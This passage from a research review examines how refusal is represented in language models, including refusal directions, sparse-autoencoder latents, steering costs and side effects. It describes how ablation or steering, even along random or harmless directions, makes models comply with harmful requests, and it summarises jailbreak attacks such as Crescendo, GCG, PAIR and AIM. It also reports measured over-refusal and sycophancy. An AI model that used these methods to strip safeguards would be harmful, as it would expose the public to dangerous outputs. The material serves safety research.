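| Best vector from mixed prompts | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A vector that is good enough for steering can be nearly useless for ablation. If all refusals share a component, and a category's vector has a cosine of 0.5 with it, then steering along the vector at strength *a* adds *a*/2 of the shared component, and doubling the strength makes up for the poor alignment. Ablation has no adjustable strength, so it removes only 0.5², or a quarter, of the shared component, and the remaining three quarters may well be enough for the model to refuse.

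This cannot be the whole explanation, because the hate speech and crime vectors are almost parallel in Gemma and still had different effects. Joad and colleagues also computed all 11 vectors at the same layer and token position, while Arditi and colleagues searched many positions for the vector that worked best.

Mixing categories helps, but the choice of prompts matters too. The best vector for Qwen came from a varied set of safety prompts, while the best vectors for Llama and Gemma came from short questions that the model had refused plainly. A vector built from varied safety prompts made Gemma answer 95.7% of the requests it had refused on safety or policy grounds, but only 25.0% of the unclear or impossible ones. So refusal seems to have a large shared component and some parts specific to the reason for refusing.

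Results from sparse autoencoders are similar. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked the 16,384 latents at a given layer of Gemma by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 latents, depending on the layer, were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. A list that long probably includes many latents that barely distinguish the two sets of prompts, which would inflate the overlap. The size of the shared core is therefore uncertain. Other latents were specific to one category, such as requests for exact predictions of the future.

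Some of the shared latents seem to be polysemantic. GPT-4 labelled one of them "Malware and doxxing requests" based on the crime prompts that activated it most, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" based on prompts about unsupported tasks. Editing that latent could affect both the refusal of a dangerous request and a harmless admission that the model cannot hear a recording. The labels are only as good as the latents, which have limits of their own.

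### Mistaken refusals

If one feature controlled the decision to refuse, mistaken refusals should involve it too. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. They compared the harmless prompts the model refused with those it answered, and the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction. The direction for mistaken refusals also differed between tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis.

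Joad and colleagues' data allow a stricter comparison. One vector contrasts harmful prompts that Gemma refused with harmful prompts it answered, and another does the same for harmless prompts. Both hold harmfulness roughly fixed and vary refusal, so they should be nearly parallel if refusal is a single feature. Their average cosine was 0.28. Noise is unlikely to explain such a low value, since repeated estimates of the same vector had cosines of 0.86 and 0.77 for the two vectors. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the harmful prompts that a model answers may be milder or better disguised than the ones it refuses.

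These results are in some tension with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, by the end of the prompt, refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones. The models and prompts differed, and no one seems to have run both analyses on the same data. But the low cosines give reason to doubt that the usual refusal direction represents only a decision to refuse.

### Refusal cones and causal independence

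A different way to count refusal features is to search for as many directions as possible that control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues extended their optimisation method to look for a cone, the set of all directions that one can make by adding non-negative amounts of several perpendicular vectors:

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ, with every *λ*ᵢ ≥ 0

Every direction in the cone should cause refusal when added and stop it when ablated. All the models tested had cones of up to five dimensions. In cones with more dimensions, more of the directions worked poorly, and in small models this began at fewer dimensions.

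A cone does not prove that there are several refusal features. If a single feature's direction ran through the middle of a five-dimensional cone, each of the cone's five perpendicular vectors would have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with it, so steering along any of them would strengthen the feature. Ablating one of the vectors would remove a fifth of the feature's strength at the edited layer, which could stop some refusals if the model refuses only when the feature exceeds some threshold.

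Perpendicular directions can also affect each other through later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues saw with the difference-in-means vector. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other direction at any layer.

They then searched for directions that control refusal and are independent, in this sense, of the difference-in-means vector and of one another. They found several, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the difference-in-means vector did. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is fairly strong evidence that there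 is more than one refusal mechanism.

It is less clear how much the model ordinarily uses these mechanisms, since an optimiser can find directions that work but play little part in normal behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text added to a prompt can suppress one of the independent directions, so the input can at least influence it. They used the same target answers for every search, and different targets might reveal other mechanisms.

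### How a refusal feature hides a correct answer

In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic examined how a refusal feature affects a model's knowledge, which none of the experiments above explains. They describe the work as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they put a statement of harmful intent before each one.

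That is about what guessing would produce. A model that always recognised the right answer and chose the other one would score close to zero, so the result looks more like interference than a consistent policy of giving false answers.

The interference occurs in attention. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector from the current token's activation and a key vector from each earlier token's activation, and multiplies query and key to get a score. Tokens with higher scores contribute more. If activations are sums of features, then the score is, to a good approximation, a sum over pairs of features:

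score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* at the current token, *b*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* at the earlier token, and *m*ᵢⱼ is a number the head has learned for that pair. A positive *m*ᵢⱼ raises the score and a negative one lowers it.

Certain heads in Haiku select the answer to a multiple-choice question. They use a pair of features: one at the current token represents the need for an answer, and the other marks the correct option. This pair's *m* is positive, so the heads copy information from the correct option. Goel and colleagues found that a second pair is involved when the intent is harmful. The first feature, which they call "refuse and redirect", is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else. The second detects harm in the tokens of an option. This pair's *m* is negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average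 for random pairs.

Suppose the correct option has a score of 3 and the incorrect one a score of 1. The usual conversion (softmax) gives the correct option 88% of the attention. If the second pair subtracts 2 from the correct option's score, each option gets 50%.

The model retained the knowledge when the harmful statement was present. Its correct-answer feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases. Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The refuse-and-redirect feature had almost no direct interaction with the correct-answer feature. It left the answer in place but blocked its usual route to the output. Such a mechanism would help explain why models keep most of their abilities when they lose refusal, and why refusal training does not remove a model's dangerous knowledge.

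The formula also shows how harm detection and refusal can be separate and still work together. The two features are multiplied, so their joint contribution is zero when the refusal feature is zero, however strongly the model detects harm. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option should therefore have worked equally well, but it did not restore accuracy consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over several features, so the others can still interact with refusal when one is suppressed. Strengthening the harm feature on the incorrect option did raise accuracy, to 81%, presumably because it lowered that option's score too.

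The same refusal feature seems to serve other purposes. Goel and colleagues found similar interactions when a user listed medical symptoms and the model recommended seeing a doctor, and when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a real one. Suppressing the feature to get better medical answers might therefore make the model more willing to help with fraud.

Haiku's base model, the version before any chat training, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements. Goel and colleagues leave open whether later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that in OLMo 3, the contrast that gives the refusal direction in the chat model gives a very different direction in the base model (cosine 0.155). The directions for moral content had almost reached their final pretraining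 form before chat training began, and chat training rotated them by about 40 degrees. In OLMo 3, at least, refusal was mostly added late, when the model already understood harm and morality.

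## What does steering a model toward refusal cost on harmless tasks?

Most chat models perform nearly as well on harmless tasks after researchers remove their refusal direction. Companies that run public chatbots usually want to strengthen refusal instead, so that the model refuses dangerous requests more reliably. Doing so has reduced performance on harmless tasks more, partly because steering also changes the model's activations on harmless prompts.

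In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened single latents in two small chat models, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how much this worsened performance on harmless tasks.

### Finding a latent that causes refusal

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 latents on Phi-3's residual stream after its sixth layer. They asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and identified the 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. Then they strengthened each latent in turn while the model answered 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a mix of safe and unsafe requests, many disguised as role play or hypothetical scenarios.

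Most of the 52 latents either barely changed the refusal rate or lowered it. Latent 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 97%, and O'Brien and colleagues chose it for their main experiments. Latent 20528 had the second-largest effect, raising them to 84%. The same procedure produced two candidates in Llama.

To strengthen a latent, they clamp it, which means holding its strength at a fixed value *c* on every token. They also add back whatever part of the activation the autoencoder fails to rebuild, so the edited activation is

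*x*′ = *x* + (*c* − *f*) *w*

where *f* is the latent's normal strength and *w* is its direction. On tokens where the latent is normally inactive, *f* is zero and clamping is the same as steering along *w* with strength *c*. An arithmetic problem therefore gets at least as large a push as a request for a bomb, where the latent may already be partly active.

### Gains and losses

The table gives percentages for latent 22373 in Phi-3 and latent 28305 in Llama, the better of the two Llama latents. The refusal rates are for Wild Guard.

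| Model and clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, no clamp | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3, 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Phi-3, 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Llama, no clamp | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| Llama, 1.5 | 72.8 | 6.9 | 65.6 | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| Llama, 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |
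| Llama, 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 7.1 |

The clamp also made Phi-3 harder to manipulate in long conversations. In a Crescendo attack, another model starts with innocent questions and works up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns. These attacks succeeded 56% of the time without the clamp, 43% with a clamp of 10 and 33% with a clamp of 12. The measure is noisy, though. For Phi-3 with a safety instruction in its system prompt, O'Brien and colleagues report an average success rate of 29% in one comparison and 71% in another, a discrepancy they attribute to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

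The latent in Phi-3 was not at all selective. Clamping it at 10 raised the refusal rate by 32 percentage points on unsafe prompts and 35 points on safe ones. Llama's latent was more selective. Clamping it at 2.5 raised the refusal rate by 20 points on unsafe prompts and 9 points on safe ones.

Over-refusal is a fairly predictable result of strengthening refusal. The drops in MMLU and GSM8K scores are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the steered Phi-3 refusing a benchmark question; it gave wrong answers instead. At a clamp of 12, its scores fell in all 57 MMLU subjects, including ones with no obvious connection to harm. Marketing fell from 89% to 41% and high-school geography from 82% to 40%. College mathematics fell by only five points, but it started at 35%, and guessing would give 25%. Across MMLU as a whole, the model lost about three quarters of its margin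 above chance.

The errors suggest a model stuck in a rut more than one that has forgotten particular facts. On MMLU, the steered Phi-3 chose option C far more often than any other. One GSM8K question asked how many units were empty in a 15-floor building with eight units per floor, three quarters of them occupied. The worked examples in the prompt all showed their steps, but the model replied with a bare "270.0". (The answer is 30.)

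The autoencoder itself does not explain the drop in scores. When Phi-3 ran on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations with no latent clamped, it lost 2.3 points on MMLU and gained slightly on the other two tests.

The drop in performance depends heavily on how strongly the model is steered. Llama's GSM8K score stayed at or above its starting value up to a clamp of 1.5, then fell to 61% at 2.5 and 7% at 3. With the other Llama latent clamped at 8, the model scored 1.7% on MMLU. That is far below what guessing would score, so the model must mostly have stopped giving usable answers.

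Weak steering can greatly reduce the success of some attacks. A GCG attack appends a string of characters, found by automated search, that makes the model likely to begin its reply with "Sure". GCG attacks optimised against Phi-3 succeeded 54% of the time. Clamping latents 22373 and 20528 together at 4 reduced this to 13%, while lowering the MMLU score by 3 points and slightly raising the GSM8K score. Such strings may work by suppressing refusal latents, in which case keeping the latents moderately active is enough to counter them. PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request, still succeeded 41% of the time at a clamp of 10.

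### Entanglement or too hard a push?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be more deeply entangled with general ability than researchers had realised. Alternatively, any large constant push may damage a model, whatever the direction represents.

One experiment by O'Brien and colleagues favours the alternative. They strengthened latent 216, which makes Phi-3 talk about philosophy. When a user asked how to end an unwanted mobile subscription, the steered model brought up Kant and the self that exists beyond appearances. Strengthening this latent reduced benchmark scores at least as much as strengthening refusal did. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the losses probably reflect a general limitation of steering with latents, which is hard to reconcile with the summary.

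But latent 216 is an imperfect control. It came from the same list of 52 latents that were active while the model refused to explain Molotov cocktails, and clamping it changed the measured refusal rates for both safe and unsafe prompts. It is also only one latent, and Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, found that latents differ in how widely their effects spread, partly in line with their geometry. A single comparison could therefore easily mislead.

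A second method, attention steering, makes selected attention heads give more weight to a highlighted passage, in this case an instruction to behave responsibly. With it, Phi-3 refused 91.6% of unsafe prompts and scored 56.3% on MMLU and 69.1% on GSM8K, all almost the same as with a clamp of 10. Attention steering adds no refusal direction, so the damage cannot be specific to latent 22373. The similar results fit the idea that strong interventions do damage in general, but they would also arise if frequent refusal itself interfered with ability, whatever method produced it.

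In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users uncritically) and a preference for immediate rewards. For each combination, Raj chose the most effective strength that kept losses on MMLU and two similar tests within three points. GSM8K scores still fell by 10 points on average at these settings, though with only 64 questions per condition, just 14 of the 56 falls were statistically clear. The rise in prediction error on Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of the steering push relative to the activation. We would expect such a strong correlation across behaviours with little in common if the size of the push were the main cause of damage.

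Under the same restriction, steering toward refusal no longer increased refusal. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models' written answers averaged 2.62 for refusal without steering and 2.51 with it. The vectors had worked on the two-choice questions used to select them, so multiple-choice tests can overstate the gain from steering as well as understate the damage.

The direction of the push must matter as well as its size. Clamping latent 22373 at 12 cut Phi-3's GSM8K score to 36%, while clamping latent 20528 at 12 left it at 77%, even though the two pushes were about the same size. It is still unclear whether refusal directions do more damage than others.

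### Which control would decide?

A random vector of the same length is too lenient a control, because most random directions have little influence on what a model writes. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94% of a random push lies in directions that don't affect the output. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) kept the activation's length and the strength of the target concept fixed while changing the rest of its direction. Random changes did the least harm, and changes along the directions in which activations vary most did the most. Compared with a random vector, almost any direction the model uses would therefore look entangled with general ability. Random pushes are not always harmless, though. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), they made some of the larger Qwen models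 drift noticeably towards English.

Another control is a vector built from the same prompts after swapping the positive and negative examples in a random half of the pairs. This keeps the vector within the part of activation space that the prompts occupy. But *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that about a quarter of such vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real refusal vector. A control that contains so much of the refusal direction would cause some of the same damage.

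Raj used both controls and a third, random vectors scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. All three had almost no effect on the target behaviour, which shows that the real vectors were specific to it. Raj did not measure how much the controls reduced GSM8K scores. The third control would be a poor choice for that, because matching the disruption on unrelated prompts removes much of the difference being tested for.

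A better test, which no one seems to have run, would clamp a few hundred other latents from the same autoencoder, each to the same value, and record the loss on each benchmark. These latents should be inactive during refusals but similar to the refusal latents in how often and how strongly they normally activate. If the refusal latents did more damage than nearly all the others, that would be good evidence that they are entangled with general ability. If they did a typical amount of damage, the size of the push would be enough to explain it. The test should also include small clamp values, since large ones may break the model for many latents and hide any difference.

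It would also help to test an equal push in the opposite direction. If one lowers a score and the other raises it, the size of the push can't be the reason. A loss in both directions would be less conclusive, because a harmless ability may depend on a readout staying within a certain range.

### Effects on other safety behaviours

Steering can change more than general ability. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for one safety goal and measured the effects on others, using 18 datasets covering nine areas. The goals were to stop the model from refusing harmful requests and to reduce two kinds of hallucination (contradicting the text provided and inventing facts) and two kinds of social bias.

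The comparison covered five methods. DIM and ACE both start from a difference-in-means vector. DIM removes the activation's component along that vector, while ACE sets the component to a typical value instead of zero. The other three methods add a vector to the activations. CAA computes it from the average difference in activations between paired multiple-choice answers. PCA uses the direction along which activations vary most, and LAT uses the direction along which differences between activations vary most.

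Side effects were largest on social behaviours such as sycophancy and unnecessarily prolonging conversations, where performance worsened by as much as 76%. Removing refusal worsened both behaviours most consistently. Sycophancy may have worsened for a reason other than features sharing a direction, since a model that rarely declines requests may also rarely contradict users.

Removing refusal also lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. The drop was severe in Llama 3.1 8B, which had also lost moral accuracy in the earlier ablation experiment, and negligible in Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering against hallucination shifted agreement with political statements by up to 25% to the right in some models and up to 28% to the left in others. Avoiding hallucination doesn't require a political shift in either direction, so the vectors probably contained something else that differed between models.

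Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average, which seems to contradict the large losses in Phi-3 and Llama. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their interventions. Siu and colleagues discarded any vector and strength that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, so they would presumably have excluded an intervention as disruptive as a clamp of 12 before testing. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The two methods that worked best against refusal were also the two that don't add a fixed vector to the activations.

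Siu and colleagues call all these unintended changes entanglement. Their overall score measures the size of the changes, counting improvements as well as losses, but does not identify their cause.

They did not test steering toward refusal, arguing that it makes models refuse everything. Strong steering does have that effect, but a clamp of 1.5 raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate by 13 points on unsafe Wild Guard prompts and only 4 points on safe ones. No one has measured how such moderate steering affects sycophancy or moral judgement.

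### Comparison with prompting

Steering's side effects also have to be compared with those of the alternatives, the simplest of which is to ask the model to behave differently. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made this comparison with a set of tests called SteerScope. They applied 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B express each of 500 concepts. They used 15 measures to assess the methods' effects, side effects and reliability. In the main prompting method, another language model writes a short passage about the concept to put before the user's instruction.

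In both models, no activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having larger side effects. The table shows average changes for Gemma 2 2B on English prompts, with each quality scored from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
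| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-in-means steering | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR learns its steering vectors through training and adjusts their strength from token to token. It expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but its answers strayed from the question more than four times as much. Plain difference-in-means steering, which most work on refusal uses, was worse than prompting on all three measures. Some steering methods beat prompting on individual side effects, so the overall result depends partly on weighting the side effects equally.

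Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target concept, and that steering the opposite way removed the improvement or turned it into a decline. Merely disturbing the activations would not produce that pattern, so at least some side effects of weak steering depend on what the direction represents. The harm from strong steering may have a different cause.

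SteerScope steers with general concepts and does not test steering toward refusal, but O'Brien and colleagues compared prompting with their clamps in Phi-3. A system prompt telling the model to be responsible left its abilities almost intact, and it scored 68.0% on MMLU and 83.5% on GSM8K. However, the prompt raised refusals of unsafe prompts only to 69.5%, and it also made the model refuse more harmless ones. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about killing a Python process, Phi-3 refused 22% with no intervention, 46% with a clamp of 12 and 55% with the system prompt.

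A model can refuse more often without getting worse at arithmetic, at least when the increase is modest. For a similar increase in refusals of unsafe prompts, Llama's clamp of 1.5 lowered the MMLU score slightly more than Phi-3's system prompt did, but it caused much less over-refusal. These are different models, though, and no one has compared prompting and weak steering in the same model at matched refusal rates.

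## Can steering toward a harmless concept weaken refusal, and can this be foreseen?

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing the language or format of answers. If harmless features share directions with refusal, this steering could unintentionally make a model answer dangerous requests.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering toward a harmless concept weakens refusal. They used JailbreakBench, which contains 100 plainly harmful requests in ten categories. Without steering, their models refused every request. They then added a vector at a middle layer, usually scaled to 0.5 or 0.75 times the average length of that layer's activations. A second language model judged whether each answer was harmful and counted incoherent answers as safe.

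### Random directions and harmless features

Even random vectors weakened refusal. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests, they raised compliance from 0% to 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama, compliance ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud. People checked 100 of Llama's answers that the judge had labelled harmful and agreed with the label on 94, so judging errors can't explain much of the increase.

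The effect of stronger steering also varied by model. On a request for a bomb-making tutorial, Falcon 3 7B's compliance peaked at 3%, at a steering strength of 0.75, and stronger steering made its answers incoherent. Llama's compliance rose to 18% at a strength of 2.

Korznikov and colleagues then steered Llama with 1,000 latents from a sparse autoencoder, and average compliance was again 4.6%. Steering with 817 of them made the model answer at least one harmful request. One latent that represents Portuguese made the model reply in Portuguese, as expected, but the model also complied with a request it would normally refuse. The latent most effective at weakening refusal represents modal verbs expressing possibility, and it made the model comply with 35 of the 100 requests.

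Random vectors produced about as much compliance on average as the latents did, so what the latents represent probably has little to do with the effect. The results therefore don't establish that Portuguese and modal verbs share directions with compliance. At the same layer and strength, latents did produce 1 to 4 points more compliance than random vectors, but that comparison used only the bomb-making request.

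Overlap with the refusal direction doesn't explain the result well either. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction. Adding a random vector 0.75 times as long as the activation therefore shifts the activation along the refusal direction by about 1.2% of its length, and does so as often towards refusal as away from it. The 30 latents that most often broke refusal had an average cosine of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. Success in one category of request was also a poor predictor of success in another, whereas a vector that suppressed refusal in general should work on many kinds of request.

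Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering disrupts how the model arrives at a refusal, since steering late layers had much less effect than steering early or middle ones. At a strength of 0.75, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%, so its abilities did not collapse generally, although multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers.

### Competing for the first few tokens

Refusal may be easy to disrupt because it depends so much on how an answer begins. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered models towards writing JSON, a rigid format that programs use to exchange data. They computed the average difference in activations between requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, then set the readout along that direction to its usual value for requests with the instruction. In Llama 2 7B, this raised the share of valid JSON answers from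 61% to 74% and compliance with 400 harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%.

In Llama 3 8B, a vector meant to reduce unnecessary refusals did more harm, raising compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 38.5% while lowering refusals of harmless ones from 2% to 0%. This is less surprising because Xiong and colleagues built the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers, so it was close to a refusal direction with the sign reversed.

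Both kinds of steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the answer. A refusal usually opens with words like "Sorry, I can't", while a JSON answer opens with a brace. Once the model has written the brace, it tends to continue answering. If this is right, the JSON and refusal features could interfere even if they are orthogonal, because they promote different tokens at the same position.

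Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless to the model. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the activations, JSON steering moved 58% of harmful requests to the harmless side. t-SNE distorts distances, so this is weaker evidence than the change in the first tokens. Their main results also don't include a comparison with a random vector of equal strength, so it is unclear how much of the 11.5% is specific to JSON.

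The opening words of a response cannot fully explain how steering weakens refusal. Korznikov and colleagues asked Llama for a scam email while steering it with a latent for brand identity. The response began with a statement that the model would not actually write one, but the scam email followed.

### The cross-effect matrix

These experiments cover one side effect, the loss of refusal. Ong and colleagues measured many in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their list of 67 behaviours, fixed in advance, includes strictness in refusing, showing empathy, using analogies and making the smallest possible change to a piece of code. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. In the three models, respectively, 52, 52 and 47 of these vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. Ong and colleagues tested only those vectors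 for side effects, but measured their effects on all 67 behaviours.

A side effect can show up only where the behaviour can occur, so the researchers used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six contexts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. They steered at five strengths and sampled four answers at each, which makes 20 answers per prompt and about 128,000 per model. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

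For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour *j* at different strengths of steering for behaviour *i*. The entry *M*ᵢⱼ in the cross-effect matrix is the average slope over all prompts. Suppose steering for humour at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 gives average empathy scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The slope is 10, so the empathy score rises by 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 points over the full range.

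Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, an increase in volunteered suggestions when the model was steered to explain its policies clearly. The number of side effects varied with the steered behaviour. In the same model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering it to detect harmful intent changed 9.

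The scores depend on the judge. A second judge from another model family ranked answers very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. A human rater met the researchers' standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours, though these included detection of harmful intent.

Many of these side effects follow a single pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Some vectors make the model give more examples, explanation and suggestions, and others make it terse. When the judge scored ordinary unsteered answers, the leading pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance, which suggests that overlapping definitions are not the main cause. Answer length by itself explains at most 19% of the effects.

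This pattern accounts for less of the change in safety, at least in the Gemma models. There it accounts for 41 to 43% of the squared size of the significant effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with 67 to 71% for all behaviours. In Qwen the figures are closer, at 60% for the safety behaviours and 68% for all behaviours. A developer who checks only whether steering makes answers longer or shorter could therefore miss much of its effect on safety.

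### Why random directions seemed harmless

In Ong and colleagues' study, random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This seems to contradict *The Rogue Scalpel*. The control covered only six combinations and one random seed, and the two studies also differ in ways that could explain the disagreement.

The studies differ in steering strength. The control almost certainly used Gemma 3 4B, where the usual strength was 0.02 times the average activation length, so the control's strength, 7.5 times the usual, was 0.15. Korznikov and colleagues steered three to five times harder, but the same relative strength can have very different effects in different models. Qwen 2.5 7B, which appears in both studies, still wrote coherent text at strengths of 0.3 to 0.8, a range that includes the 0.5 at which random vectors broke its refusals. Repeating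 the random control in Qwen at 0.5 would be a much more direct comparison.

The prompts also differ. Every request in JailbreakBench is plainly harmful and the unsteered models refused them all, so compliance could only go up. Only a sixth of Ong and colleagues' prompts are borderline-harmful, and some of those are harmless requests that sound alarming. If a model already answers such a request, steering cannot weaken its refusal.

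The choice of measure may matter most, because averaging can hide occasional lapses. Suppose that random steering made a model answer 4.6% of harmful requests, and that each lapse moved its refusal score by the full three points. The average change would be 0.14 points on harmful requests, but only about 0.02 over all 96 prompts, of which 16 are borderline-harmful. The cross-effect matrix can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.10 to 0.12, so a loss of refusal as large as the one in Llama could go unnoticed.

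Fitting a straight line can also hide damage that occurs in both directions. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from behaviours such as power-seeking. They then tried harmful requests wrapped in AIM, a prompt that asks the model to play an amoral character. The attack's success rate rose by 19.0 points at a strength of −1.5 and by 13.8 points at +1.5. A line through those two results slopes slightly downwards, as if positive steering made the model a little safer. Random vectors have no preferred sign, so the harmful effects of steering in each direction are especially likely to cancel out in the slope.

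The two results are therefore compatible. Steering in a random direction may leave average behaviour almost unchanged and still cause the model to comply with an occasional request it would otherwise refuse. A few dangerous answers in a hundred is a serious failure rate for a public chatbot.

### Why cosine similarity is a poor guide

A developer would like to know about side effects before steering. The obvious check is whether the vectors for two behaviours have high cosine similarity. If they do, steering toward one behaviour should increase the other.

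Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a forecast based on it must give the same answer for the effect of steering toward A on B as for the effect of steering toward B on A. The actual effects often differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering for disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. Ong and colleagues tested each of these pairs separately and confirmed nearly all of them.

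Suppose A changes B by *a*, B changes A by *b*, and a symmetric measure predicts *p* for both. The total squared error is

(*a* − *p*)² + (*b* − *p*)²

The best possible *p* is the average of *a* and *b*, which leaves an error of (*a* − *b*)²/2. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is −0.4, the best prediction is zero, and the measure explains none of the variation. Replacing cosine with any other symmetric measure would not help.

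Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine predicts these effects poorly. The symmetric part of the matrix, which averages the two effects in each pair, contains about 60 to 65% of the total squared size of the effects, and a perfect symmetric measure could in principle capture most of that. Ong and colleagues tested cosine by leaving out one behaviour at a time and predicting its effects from the rest. Plain cosine explained 6% of the variance in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen. Correcting for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others raised this to 22% and 23% in the Gemma models but lowered it in Qwen. Choosing the best version for a new model would therefore require the measurements that the check is meant to replace.

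### Closeness to the refusal direction

The usual safety check compares a steering vector with the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found that it did not work. If it did, a vector's closeness to the refusal direction would have a clear positive correlation with how much it increased refusal. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. None was reliably different from zero, but the data rule out a true correlation above about 0.2.

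Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They steered six models for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and measured the change in compliance with plainly harmful requests. Compliance rose when the steering vector pointed away from the refusal direction and fell when it pointed towards it. Within each model, the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction explained 61% to 92% of the variation in this change.

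Nine behaviours per model is very few, so the weakest of those correlations, −0.78, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to −0.95. Some of the nine vectors also pointed clearly towards or away from refusal, which makes a trend easier to see. Ong and colleagues had 46 to 51 vectors per model, but they measured refusal with a score averaged over many prompts that gave the model no reason to refuse. Their refusal direction also seems to come from prompts that call for more or less strictness, whereas Li and colleagues, like Arditi and colleagues, contrasted harmful with harmless requests.

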